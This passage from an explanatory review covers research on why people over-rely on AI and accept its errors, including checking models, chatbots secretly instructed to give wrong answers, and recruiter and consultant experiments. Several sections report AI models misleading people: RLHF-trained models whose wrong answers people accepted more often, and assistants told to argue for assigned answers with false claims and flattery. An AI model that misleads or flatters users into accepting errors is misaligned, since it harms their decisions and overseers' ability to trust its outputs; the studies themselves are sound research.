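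Real workers probably do not switch this abruptly. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that rises with the amount delegated, the jump became a gradual transition, although over-delegation remained. They also fitted the model to one clinician from a chest X-ray dataset. The clinician matched the experts' diagnoses in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% when working with an AI, which matched them in 36.8% by itself. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI and, as estimated from the model, caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The researchers present this as a demonstration of how to feed data into the model, and data from one clinician could not test it.

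### Checking for as long as it pays

In Dell'Acqua's model a check is all or nothing, which helps to produce the initial rise in errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search that can last any length of time. If a draft contains an error, the time needed to find it varies, with an average of κ minutes, and the chance of having missed it shrinks exponentially as the search goes on. Repairing an error now costs *R* minutes, while missing it costs *c* minutes later. Someone who knows the AI's error rate *q* and wants to minimise total time should follow this rule:

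checking time = κ·ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Checking saves no time overall when the AI's error rate is below the threshold q†. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The best checking time is about 16 minutes if the AI is wrong 20% of the time and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time.

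Under this rule, the undetected-error rate is 0.85% in both cases. As the AI improves, the person reduces checking by just enough to cancel the gain in quality, so the only benefit is saved time. The share of the AI's errors that go undetected rises tenfold, from about 4% to 42%, even though the person is no more careless than before. Quality improves only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85% and the person stops checking. The exact cancellation depends on the assumption of exponential search. Under other assumptions about how people find errors, the undetected-error rate changes as the AI improves.

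By contrast, if a tool supplies sources or tests that halve the average search time, the threshold also halves, and half as many errors go undetected. In this model, making an AI's errors easier to find improves quality more than making them rarer, until they are rare enough to ignore.

### Is it a mistake to check less?

This behaviour is rational by the standards of the person doing the checking. If each wrong decision in Dell'Acqua's example counts as a loss of 1 and each investigation as a loss of 0.2, the person's average loss falls with every gain in precision, from 0.20 to 0.16, 0.09 and 0.05. A better signal can never leave a person who understands it worse off, because they could always act as if it were worse.

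Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that rational people may even follow an AI that they know to be less accurate than themselves. With a reward γ for a right answer, a penalty β for a wrong one and an effort cost λ for working it out, a person accepts the AI's answer when:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10 points, and the effort of working out the answer is equivalent to losing 1 point. Someone who would be right 89% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, because their extra accuracy is worth only 0.9 points, less than the 1 point of effort. The accuracy advantage a person needs to make thinking worthwhile shrinks as the stakes rise, but it disappears only if thinking takes no effort.

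The person who saves effort by not checking often does not bear the loss from an error. A defence lawyer who skips a check saves himself an hour but puts his client's appeal at risk. Suppose that in Dell'Acqua's example each wrong decision causes a loss of 1 to the person deciding and a further loss of 9 to a client, and that the person ignores the client's loss and so behaves as before. Their average combined loss is 0.20 with the useless AI, then 0.52, 0.42 and 0.25 as the AI improves. The person gains from each improvement, but even with the most precise of these AIs the pair are worse off than when the person had to investigate everything. At a precision of 3, a person who took the client's loss into account would leave 33% of cases unchecked instead of 74%, and joint error would be 0.2% instead of 3.7%.

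Huang and colleagues model the conflict between worker and employer by giving the employer its own payoff, which usually puts more weight on success and less on the worker's effort than the worker's does. Access to AI can reduce the worker's value to the employer only if the two payoffs differ, but then it can do so even if the worker is rational and knows exactly how good the AI is.

An employer could pay people to check an AI's work. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that the pay needed to ensure consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. As a simple illustration, if each check takes effort that an employee values at $1 and the employer pays only for errors found, the reward must be at least $5 per error when a fifth of outputs are wrong, and at least $100 when one in a hundred is.

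Targeted rewards may reduce over-reliance. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with an AI's help and paid some of them a bonus for classifying images correctly by themselves. The bonus reduced over-reliance when it applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence. A flat bonus on every image encouraged people to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy.

### Telling a sensible bet from a bias

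Bias accounts explain the same behaviour without assuming that people make a sensible calculation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking at the evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues warned that people may also mistake fluency for accuracy. *The Decision to Verify (2026)* cites research in which explanations from ChatGPT lowered people's accuracy when its answer was wrong, and other research in which people with access to AI checked facts less on medical questions and did worse. Neither finding proves bias, because an explanation is normally some evidence that an answer is right, and looking things up takes time.

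Users who check too little because they overestimate the AI can also look lazy. In Lijo's model, a person who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task. But that person lets through ten times as many errors and, counting the time spent dealing with them, loses about 33 minutes overall. A person who underestimates the AI's reliability by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes, so a user who is unsure of the AI's error rate does better to overestimate it.

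Readers of published results can easily mistake one cause for another. Lijo gives the example of consultants who used AI on a task it handled badly and finished faster but were wrong more often. The results do not show whether they trusted the AI too much, or judged its reliability correctly and saw little reason to spend time checking in an experiment with low stakes.

Experiments could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

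- Tell people the AI's true error rate on the task. Those who had overestimated the AI should start checking more, while those who had it right should carry on as before.
- Raise the cost of an error to the person checking. A person weighing costs will check more. A person whose attention has lapsed in the way Bainbridge described may not manage to, however much they want to.
- Make the answer more polished while keeping its error rate the same and telling people what that rate is. If they then check less, they are responding to the polish. Without being told the rate, they might reasonably take polish as a clue to quality.
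- Put the contrary evidence in plain view, so that checking costs almost nothing. The rational models predict that over-reliance will nearly vanish, so people who still accept the wrong answer are probably biased.

Lijo ran a version of the first test with AI models in place of people. One model reviewed briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When told the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, although it tended to check everything or nothing. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. This shows that a false belief alone can produce over-reliance, but an AI reviewer with costs written into its instructions is a poor guide to how a tired human behaves.

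The models above leave out how people form their beliefs from experience. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System (2026)* simulates users who choose between solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer and verifying it, and who update their beliefs after seeing the outcome. In real work, people who don't check the answer often can't see the outcome. A user who stops checking after a run of good answers may therefore never see the error that would have changed their mind. If the tasks then become more difficult, a decision to stop checking that was sensible at the time could turn into over-reliance.

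## Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

Several teams of researchers have arranged for an AI to give wrong answers and watched what people did with them.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026). Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind and a right one that takes some thought. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

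A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and people could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants had no chatbot, and they got 46% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

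The 80% is the rate at which participants accepted wrong advice, but it overstates the harm. Participants did not commit to an answer before seeing the chatbot's, and people without the chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only people who opened it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where they consulted it and it was wrong. That assumption fits the later experiments, in which people who hardly used the chatbot did about as well as people without one.

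People with the chatbot scored about 51% on average across its right and wrong answers, slightly better than people working alone, even though it was wrong half the time. If its right answers raised scores and its wrong answers lowered them by as much as they did here, the chatbot would have helped on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. This threshold is low partly because the test is designed to mislead people, so they would have got few questions right on their own, which limited how much the chatbot's wrong answers could lower their scores.

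In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to increase reliance on the chatbot, but it did not clearly do so. With the limit, people opened the chatbot on 50% of questions and followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 54% and 75% without the limit. The limit mainly made people worse at the questions, cutting their accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%. Hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% right when it was correct, well above what unhurried people got without AI, but only 12% when it was wrong.

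The third experiment offered some participants money for right answers and told them after each question whether they were right. They accepted 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80% in the control group, and also accepted slightly more of its right ones. Because the payments and the feedback came together, it is unclear which of them helped.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors. When Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments, they found that people who did better on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, resisted the errors more. In the second experiment, however, neither trait predicted whether people followed the chatbot once they had opened it. More intelligent participants may have resisted because they could solve the puzzles themselves, not because they were more sceptical of AI.

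### Does "cognitive surrender" need a new theory?

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a particular task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. They also consider surrender broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether. They take automation bias to cover only specific errors in response to automated tools.

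The experiments do not show that people stopped deliberating. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as "surrender" and rejecting it for the right answer as "offloading". They found surrender in 73% of cases and offloading in 20%. In the other 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as surrendering, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. "Offloading" here means overruling the AI, which is almost the opposite of delegating to it. The count also leaves out people who copied right answers without thinking.

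The rational models described earlier offer a simpler explanation. Participants probably thought of chatbots as generally competent, and they couldn't see the instructions that made this one fail. If someone solves fewer than half of such puzzles alone, it makes sense for them to follow an adviser they expect to be right most of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational and may even be optimal.

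They also reason that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, telling them about its errors should weaken their deference. It did, though some deference remained. But each participant in that experiment could use the chatbot on six questions, and if they opened it about half the time, as people did across the experiments, they typically saw only one or two wrong answers. That is little evidence against a belief formed over months of ordinary use. The results can be explained without a third system of thought, although "cognitive surrender" is a convenient name for uncritical acceptance.

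### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

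In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% with it. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers, and the rate fell from 44% to 3%. The rate also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, so the effect did not depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

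People with AI also gave fewer right answers. Across the conditions without money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These participants answered more accurately and, when advice was optional, asked for it less often. But those with AI still declined to answer only 2% to 8% of the time.

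Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this change cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know it was usually wrong, and most people who believe they have just been told the answer will stop saying that they don't know it. Without a penalty for errors, they lose nothing by answering. Even with the 10-cent stakes, answering pays on average whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and participants could reasonably expect that of a chatbot's answer about a well-known film.

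The loss of right answers is stronger evidence of over-reliance. About two-thirds of the right answers people would have given without AI disappeared, so some participants must have abandoned a correct memory or a good guess for the chatbot's made-up answer. But they may have had good reason to doubt a vague memory of a detail such as a turtle's colour.

The size of this loss depends on the choice of questions and model. In July 2026 the researchers put the six questions to newer models. By their answer key, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six, missing only the question about Monica's vehicle, a Toyota Aygo. A participant who copied either model would have scored 83%, about three times what people scored unaided, and the same reliance on the AI would have looked like good judgement. Marcoccia and colleagues say they were not trying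 to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. They leave open whether people give up answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

### When the assistant keeps being wrong

If people over-rely on AI only because they start with too high an opinion of it, seeing it make errors should correct them. Jones and colleagues tested this with the reasoning questions described earlier. Each participant had four conversations with an assistant that was right every time, half the time or never. In a fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's initial answer. The assistant ran on GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to use false information. Participants knew only that they were talking to an advisor that "may not always be correct".

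Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table gives the share who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's initial answer to the fifth question | Told the right answers? | After four right answers from the assistant | After four wrong answers from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
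| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned from the assistant's record only when they had feedback. Without it, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The bad assistant seems more persuasive in the last row, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Even with feedback, 61% of unsure participants followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times. However, Jones and colleagues calculated that people this unsure would switch by chance about 40% of the time, so the assistant's influence was smaller than the 61% suggests.

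Trust fell with experience, but reliance did not always fall with it. Unsure participants with feedback rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one, yet most still took the always-wrong assistant's advice. Unsure participants without feedback judged that the always-right assistant made fewer errors, but they relied on both equally. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with participants who had no feedback, they accepted 81% of its true claims and only 48% of its false ones. They did not conclude that they should be warier of the assistant next time.

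Reliance also started high. In the fourth experiment, participants adopted the assistant's answer in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had a track record. Human advisers, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers, persuaded participants in 50% of such conversations. The AI's advantage probably did not come from passing as a person, since 94% of the people who had talked to it identified it as an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages and used far more mathematics.

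Among unsure participants who received feedback, those whose assistant had been right four times accepted a wrong fifth answer 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those whose assistant had been right only half the time. Both groups had the same model with the same instructions to persuade, so the better record probably made participants more likely to accept the next error, an effect that matters as AI becomes more reliable. The groups had only 24 and 21 people, so the exact rates are uncertain.

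Even at these rates, people would accept only about 19 errors per 100 answers from an assistant that was wrong a fifth of the time, compared with 36 from one that was wrong half the time.

A good record may make the AI more persuasive simply because people learn how well its answers predict the truth, without forming any special bond with it. Some participants received only a one-line hint from the AI instead of a conversation. Hints were much less persuasive overall, but with feedback, a good record raised their success from 6% to 25%, and the researchers found no clear difference between this benefit and the one in conversations. Conversation still gave the AI other ways to influence people. Of the techniques the researchers identified, flattery was most consistently associated with success, but they did not vary it at random, so they could not show that it caused people to agree.

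People who enjoyed effortful thinking were again more resistant, but self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict resistance. Participants had no financial reason to be accurate and held all five conversations in one sitting, so people with more at stake or longer experience might learn more.

### Confidence in AI-assisted answers

People who accept an AI's errors often also feel more confident. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65% without the chatbot and 77% with it, and did not clearly fall as people faced more wrong answers. With the film questions, which people knew little about, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell.

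People should be more confident when they get good advice than when they get bad advice. After every question in their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked participants how confident they were. Confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, the odds of a right answer were 22% higher for every extra 10 points of confidence.

*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes an Aalto University study in which about 500 people worked on reasoning problems from the American law-school admission test and judged their own scores. Half of them used ChatGPT, and the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and they often pasted in the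 problem and accepted the solution without checking it.

Koch (2026) reviews research on AI and self-assessment in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* and gives larger samples for the two Aalto experiments, 246 and 452 people. According to Koch, participants in the first experiment scored about 3 points above a benchmark with AI's help and overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People commonly overestimate their performance without AI too, so AI cannot have caused all of that overestimate.

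Using ChatGPT changed who was overconfident. Normally, the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most, which is called the Dunning–Kruger effect. With ChatGPT this pattern disappeared, and people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident. One possible reason is that people who paste in a problem and copy the solution are estimating ChatGPT's accuracy when they estimate their own score. If they expect it to be right 90% of the time and it is right 75% of the time, they will overestimate their score and also see too little reason to check its answers. They may know how AI works without knowing how often it fails at law-school problems.

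Other research that Koch reviews suggests that the way an AI presents its answers matters. In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made users more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and that the effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overestimated their own competence tended to under-rely on AI, rejecting advice they should have accepted.

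### Planted errors and real ones

Experiments with planted errors can directly measure how often people accept wrong advice, but the results vary too much to give a single rate. Even when people were confident in a correct answer, they switched to the assistant's wrong answer 21% to 67% of the time, depending on the assistant's record and whether they had feedback.

These designs cannot show how often real users encounter such errors, because the experimenters chose the error rates. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers that people were already inclined to give, and told their online participants not to use other aids. Jones and colleagues had a model deliberately defend its errors, whereas a chatbot that makes an unplanned error may retract it when a user objects. Outside an experiment, people can look up a film or search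 a document for an invented witness, though they may not bother.

These experiments also can't show whether a stronger model would change the result, because the researchers used the same underlying model within each comparison of right and wrong advice. A stronger model would be wrong less often and on different questions, and it might also defend its errors better. For example, GPT-5.5 would have given users five acceptable answers about the films and one wrong answer, that Monica rides a scooter. The film experiments can't show whether those users would have been more likely to believe the wrong answer.

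## Experiments comparing stronger and weaker AI

Researchers can test whether people catch fewer errors as AI improves by giving similar people AIs of different quality and comparing what they do. They can also check whether stronger models make errors that are harder to notice.

### Recruiters with a better or worse algorithm

Dell'Acqua tested his model, in which people check an AI less when it is more precise, on 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing platform. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each candidate was at mathematics. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

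He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One had no AI, and the others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always. Recruiters learned from the instructions how accurate their AI was, then tried it on eight applications with feedback before starting the 32 that counted. The table covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Its figure for each AI group is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's AI.

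| AI | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Practically always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI worked harder, as measured by time. Compared with recruiters who had no AI, they spent about 10 seconds longer on each application, while those with the better AI spent slightly less time. The number of clicks, which revealed further sections of an application, did not differ reliably between the groups. The extra effort therefore seems to have gone more into thinking about the information than into looking for more of it.

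It is much less certain that the weaker AI's users judged better. They made right decisions only one percentage point more often than the better AI's users, and if AI quality made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer on the confidence-weighted score, which, for decisions made with extreme confidence, gives 10 points if they are right and 1 point if they are wrong. This result was still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis took into account). A hesitant mistake scores higher than a confident one, so the weaker AI's users may have scored higher partly because they were less sure when they were wrong.

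Both imperfect AIs appear to have helped compared with no AI, but only the weaker AI's benefit was statistically significant. The better AI's two-point gain in correct decisions could be due to chance. Perfect AI helped far more than either.

Over-reliance can explain only part of the errors made by recruiters with the better AI, whom Dell'Acqua describes as "falling asleep at the wheel". They made about 26 wrong decisions per 100 applications, while their AI made about 15 wrong recommendations. Even if they accepted all 15, at least 11 of their errors came from rejecting correct recommendations. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the AI. The recruiters with perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

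Recruiters followed the better AI in 74% of cases and the weaker one in 53%. They also spent less time when working with the better AI. Dell'Acqua does not report the percentages separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the experiment does not show how often either group accepted wrong advice.

The weaker AI mainly helped experienced recruiters, raising their share of right decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters. Perfect AI helped the less experienced recruiters more, raising their share by 16.8 points, compared with 10.9 for experienced ones. Dell'Acqua attributes the difference to experienced people trusting their own judgement more, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is always right.

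The instructions also described one imperfect AI as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to these descriptions as much as to the accuracy of the recommendations. If so, an employer might keep people attentive by describing a good AI more modestly instead of giving them a worse one.

### Thirteen language models

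Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, studied people using language models of very different strengths, whereas Dell'Acqua's algorithms gave bare recommendations. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their jobs, such as revising a financial report or assessing contracts with suppliers. Merali randomly gave each person either no AI or one of 13 models. Experts graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more raised the pay from $15 to $30. For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had experts grade what the models produced by themselves.

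When the models worked alone, their scores rose steadily with training compute, by about half a point for each tenfold increase, and the best models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, and the model they used made no detectable difference. People with the weakest models improved on output that scored 3.3 to 3.7 by itself. Those with the strongest models submitted work that scored about a point or more below what the model produced alone.

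Copying from the strongest models would have raised people's grades and probably earned many of them the bonus, so uncritical acceptance cannot explain why the grades stayed flat. Merali concludes that people lowered the quality of good output towards their own standard. They may also have described the task incompletely and received a worse answer than the model could have given. The grades do not measure how many of a model's errors people adopted, and the average could have stayed the same while obvious errors fell and subtle ones rose.

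Each year of progress in AI models was associated with about 8% less time per task, while quality stayed steady. This pattern resembles the outcome of Lijo's checking rule, under which people use a better AI to save effort and let through as many errors as before. But checking in Lijo's model only removes errors, so the model can't explain why some people did worse than their AI would have done alone.

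An earlier translation experiment by Merali, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), had a different result. Translators using a model trained with ten times as much computation took 12.3% less time and scored about 0.25 points higher out of 7, so some of the model's improvement carried over to their work. The results may differ because a translator can use a good draft almost unchanged, while a consultant has to adapt it to a client's instructions.

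*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the probability that a person will rely on a wrong answer that a model has stated with confidence. This is closer to counting accepted errors, which neither of the previous two experiments did. The estimate was nearly 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and weaker model from Meta.

The researchers estimated these probabilities by multiplying how often people relied on confident phrases, which was about 65% on average, by how often each model was confidently wrong. The difference between the models therefore comes mainly from how often they make confident errors. If a strong model's errors are also more convincing in themselves, this calculation would not account for that.

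### Choosing which tasks to give the AI

In all these experiments the researchers chose the tasks, but people usually decide for themselves what to give an AI, based on what they have seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a human generalisation function, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to get school arithmetic right, but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature.

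A benchmark, or standard test, gives every model the same questions. If people choose the questions, the average accuracy they experience is:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of the questions given to model *f* that are question *x*, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not. A more accurate model has t = 1 on more questions, but its accuracy may also lead people to bring it different questions, which changes h.

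Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. After trying the weaker model, she correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic, so she gives it only those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The stronger model impresses her, so she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers. The share of right answers falls from 100% to 67%, even though the stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can.

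Whether she is worse off with the stronger model depends on how much harm errors do. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, she ends up with 100 points with either model. If a wrong answer loses more than a right one gains, as it might for a doctor or an engineer, she does better with the weaker model.

The researchers measured how people generalise by asking them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them its response to a different question, and asking again. They collected about 19,000 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks. People did not change their minds for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change seemed likely. They then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict when people would change their minds. BERT predicted that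 people are more likely to do so after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues used the predicted beliefs to score eight models. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if not, the score for one question is:

score = y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b)

The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α sets the weight given to wrong answers. With α at 1, the score suits a user who gives the model any question it seems more than 50% likely to answer correctly, and with α at 99, that threshold rises to 99%. The researchers rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. The table shows three of the eight models, from weakest to strongest.

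| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 did best of the eight models when errors mattered no more than right answers, and also at the 90% threshold. It came last only at the 99% threshold, where all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how confident people would have been in the model on the questions it got wrong. That confidence works out at a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, so people would have been about equally overconfident in the two models on those questions, though GPT-4 got fewer wrong.

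The evidence for a reversal in practice is therefore weak. Vafa and colleagues prove that a stronger model can do worse on the tasks people choose for it, but the reversal they measured is tiny and comes from simulated beliefs. Nobody in the study handed a task to a model. Survey participants also saw only one answer from an unnamed model, while regular users form their opinions over hundreds of answers and learn some of a model's weaknesses.

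The mechanism still matters for interpreting other experiments. When researchers fix the questions, a stronger model can only make fewer errors or the same number, so they cannot observe whether people respond to a better model by giving it tasks it cannot yet do reliably. Some of the failures in this study would surprise most users. For example, Llama-2 correctly worked out where the players in a football puzzle ended up, then failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording.

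### Are stronger models' errors harder to spot?

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models from several families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Earlier models often avoided questions they could not answer. Larger models with more training in following instructions were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to questions the earlier models would have avoided. People checking the answers frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. At every level of difficulty, including easy questions, the models made errors that people did not reliably catch.

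A non-answer does not mislead users, so replacing non-answers with wrong answers gives them more errors to accept, even if each error is no more convincing. A developer could address this by training the model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks an answer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's preferences described earlier, makes a model's errors more convincing. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their answers more often. The share of wrong answers that people judged to be right rose by about 24 percentage points on the text questions and 18 on the programming problems.

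Wen and colleagues showed that training a model for approval can make its errors harder to spot, even when its capability on the tasks has not improved. Their result would apply to more capable models only if developers produced them through the same kind of training, and people might have found more of the errors if they had checked for longer. Current models far surpass those used in both studies. Later research has examined which kinds of error stronger models make and which kinds people miss, but mostly in separate studies.

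#### Errors that people make too

A person is likely to miss an AI's error if they would have made the same one. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines whether stronger models make errors that look more like human ones. It relies on a theory that people keep several possibilities in mind and drop those that seem not to match new information. This is efficient, but people sometimes drop a possibility too early.

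One example is about a card game. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, because Sally's king seems to confirm the first possibility. But Sally could also have a king if the second possibility is the true one, so nothing follows about Mary's hand.

The researchers generated 383 problems that the theory predicts people will get wrong, and gave them to 38 models. They measured each model's strength by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In higher-rated models, a larger share of the wrong answers were fallacies that the theory predicts people will commit. The correlation was 0.36, so a model's rating accounted for about 13% of the variation in that share.

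The same trend appeared when the researchers measured strength by training computation, for 19 of the models, or by scores on a set of benchmarks, for nine. These checks are useful because a rating based on votes might favour models that reason in ways people find natural, and the trend would then reflect human-likeness as much as capability.

Stronger models did not make more of these fallacies overall. The average model got 41% of the problems right, and stronger models were not right more often. This is unusual, since stronger models do better on most tests. The researchers had chosen problems that tempt people into error, and they limited how long reasoning models could work on each one. Today's models might do much better, and the trend might not continue.

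No people judged the answers, so the study cannot show that anyone would have missed the errors, though many probably would have. Someone who believes that Mary has an ace will find nothing wrong when an AI gives the same answer, and rereading the problem may only make them more certain. Richardson and colleagues found that presenting the same facts in the opposite order significantly reduced the fallacies for most of the models. A user who tried both orders would therefore often get two different answers and have a reason to look more closely.

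#### Missing steps

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws people notice in an AI's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people a picture and short description of one situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable and the reasoning behind that verdict. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had altered the rest in one of three ways.

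| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| An important step left out (omission) | 39.4% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |
| An invented detail added (hallucination) | 66.3% |

Omissions were the hardest to detect. A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but a reader can notice a missing step only by working out what should have been there. Readers may also have thought some steps too obvious to state, in which case leaving them out was not a real error.

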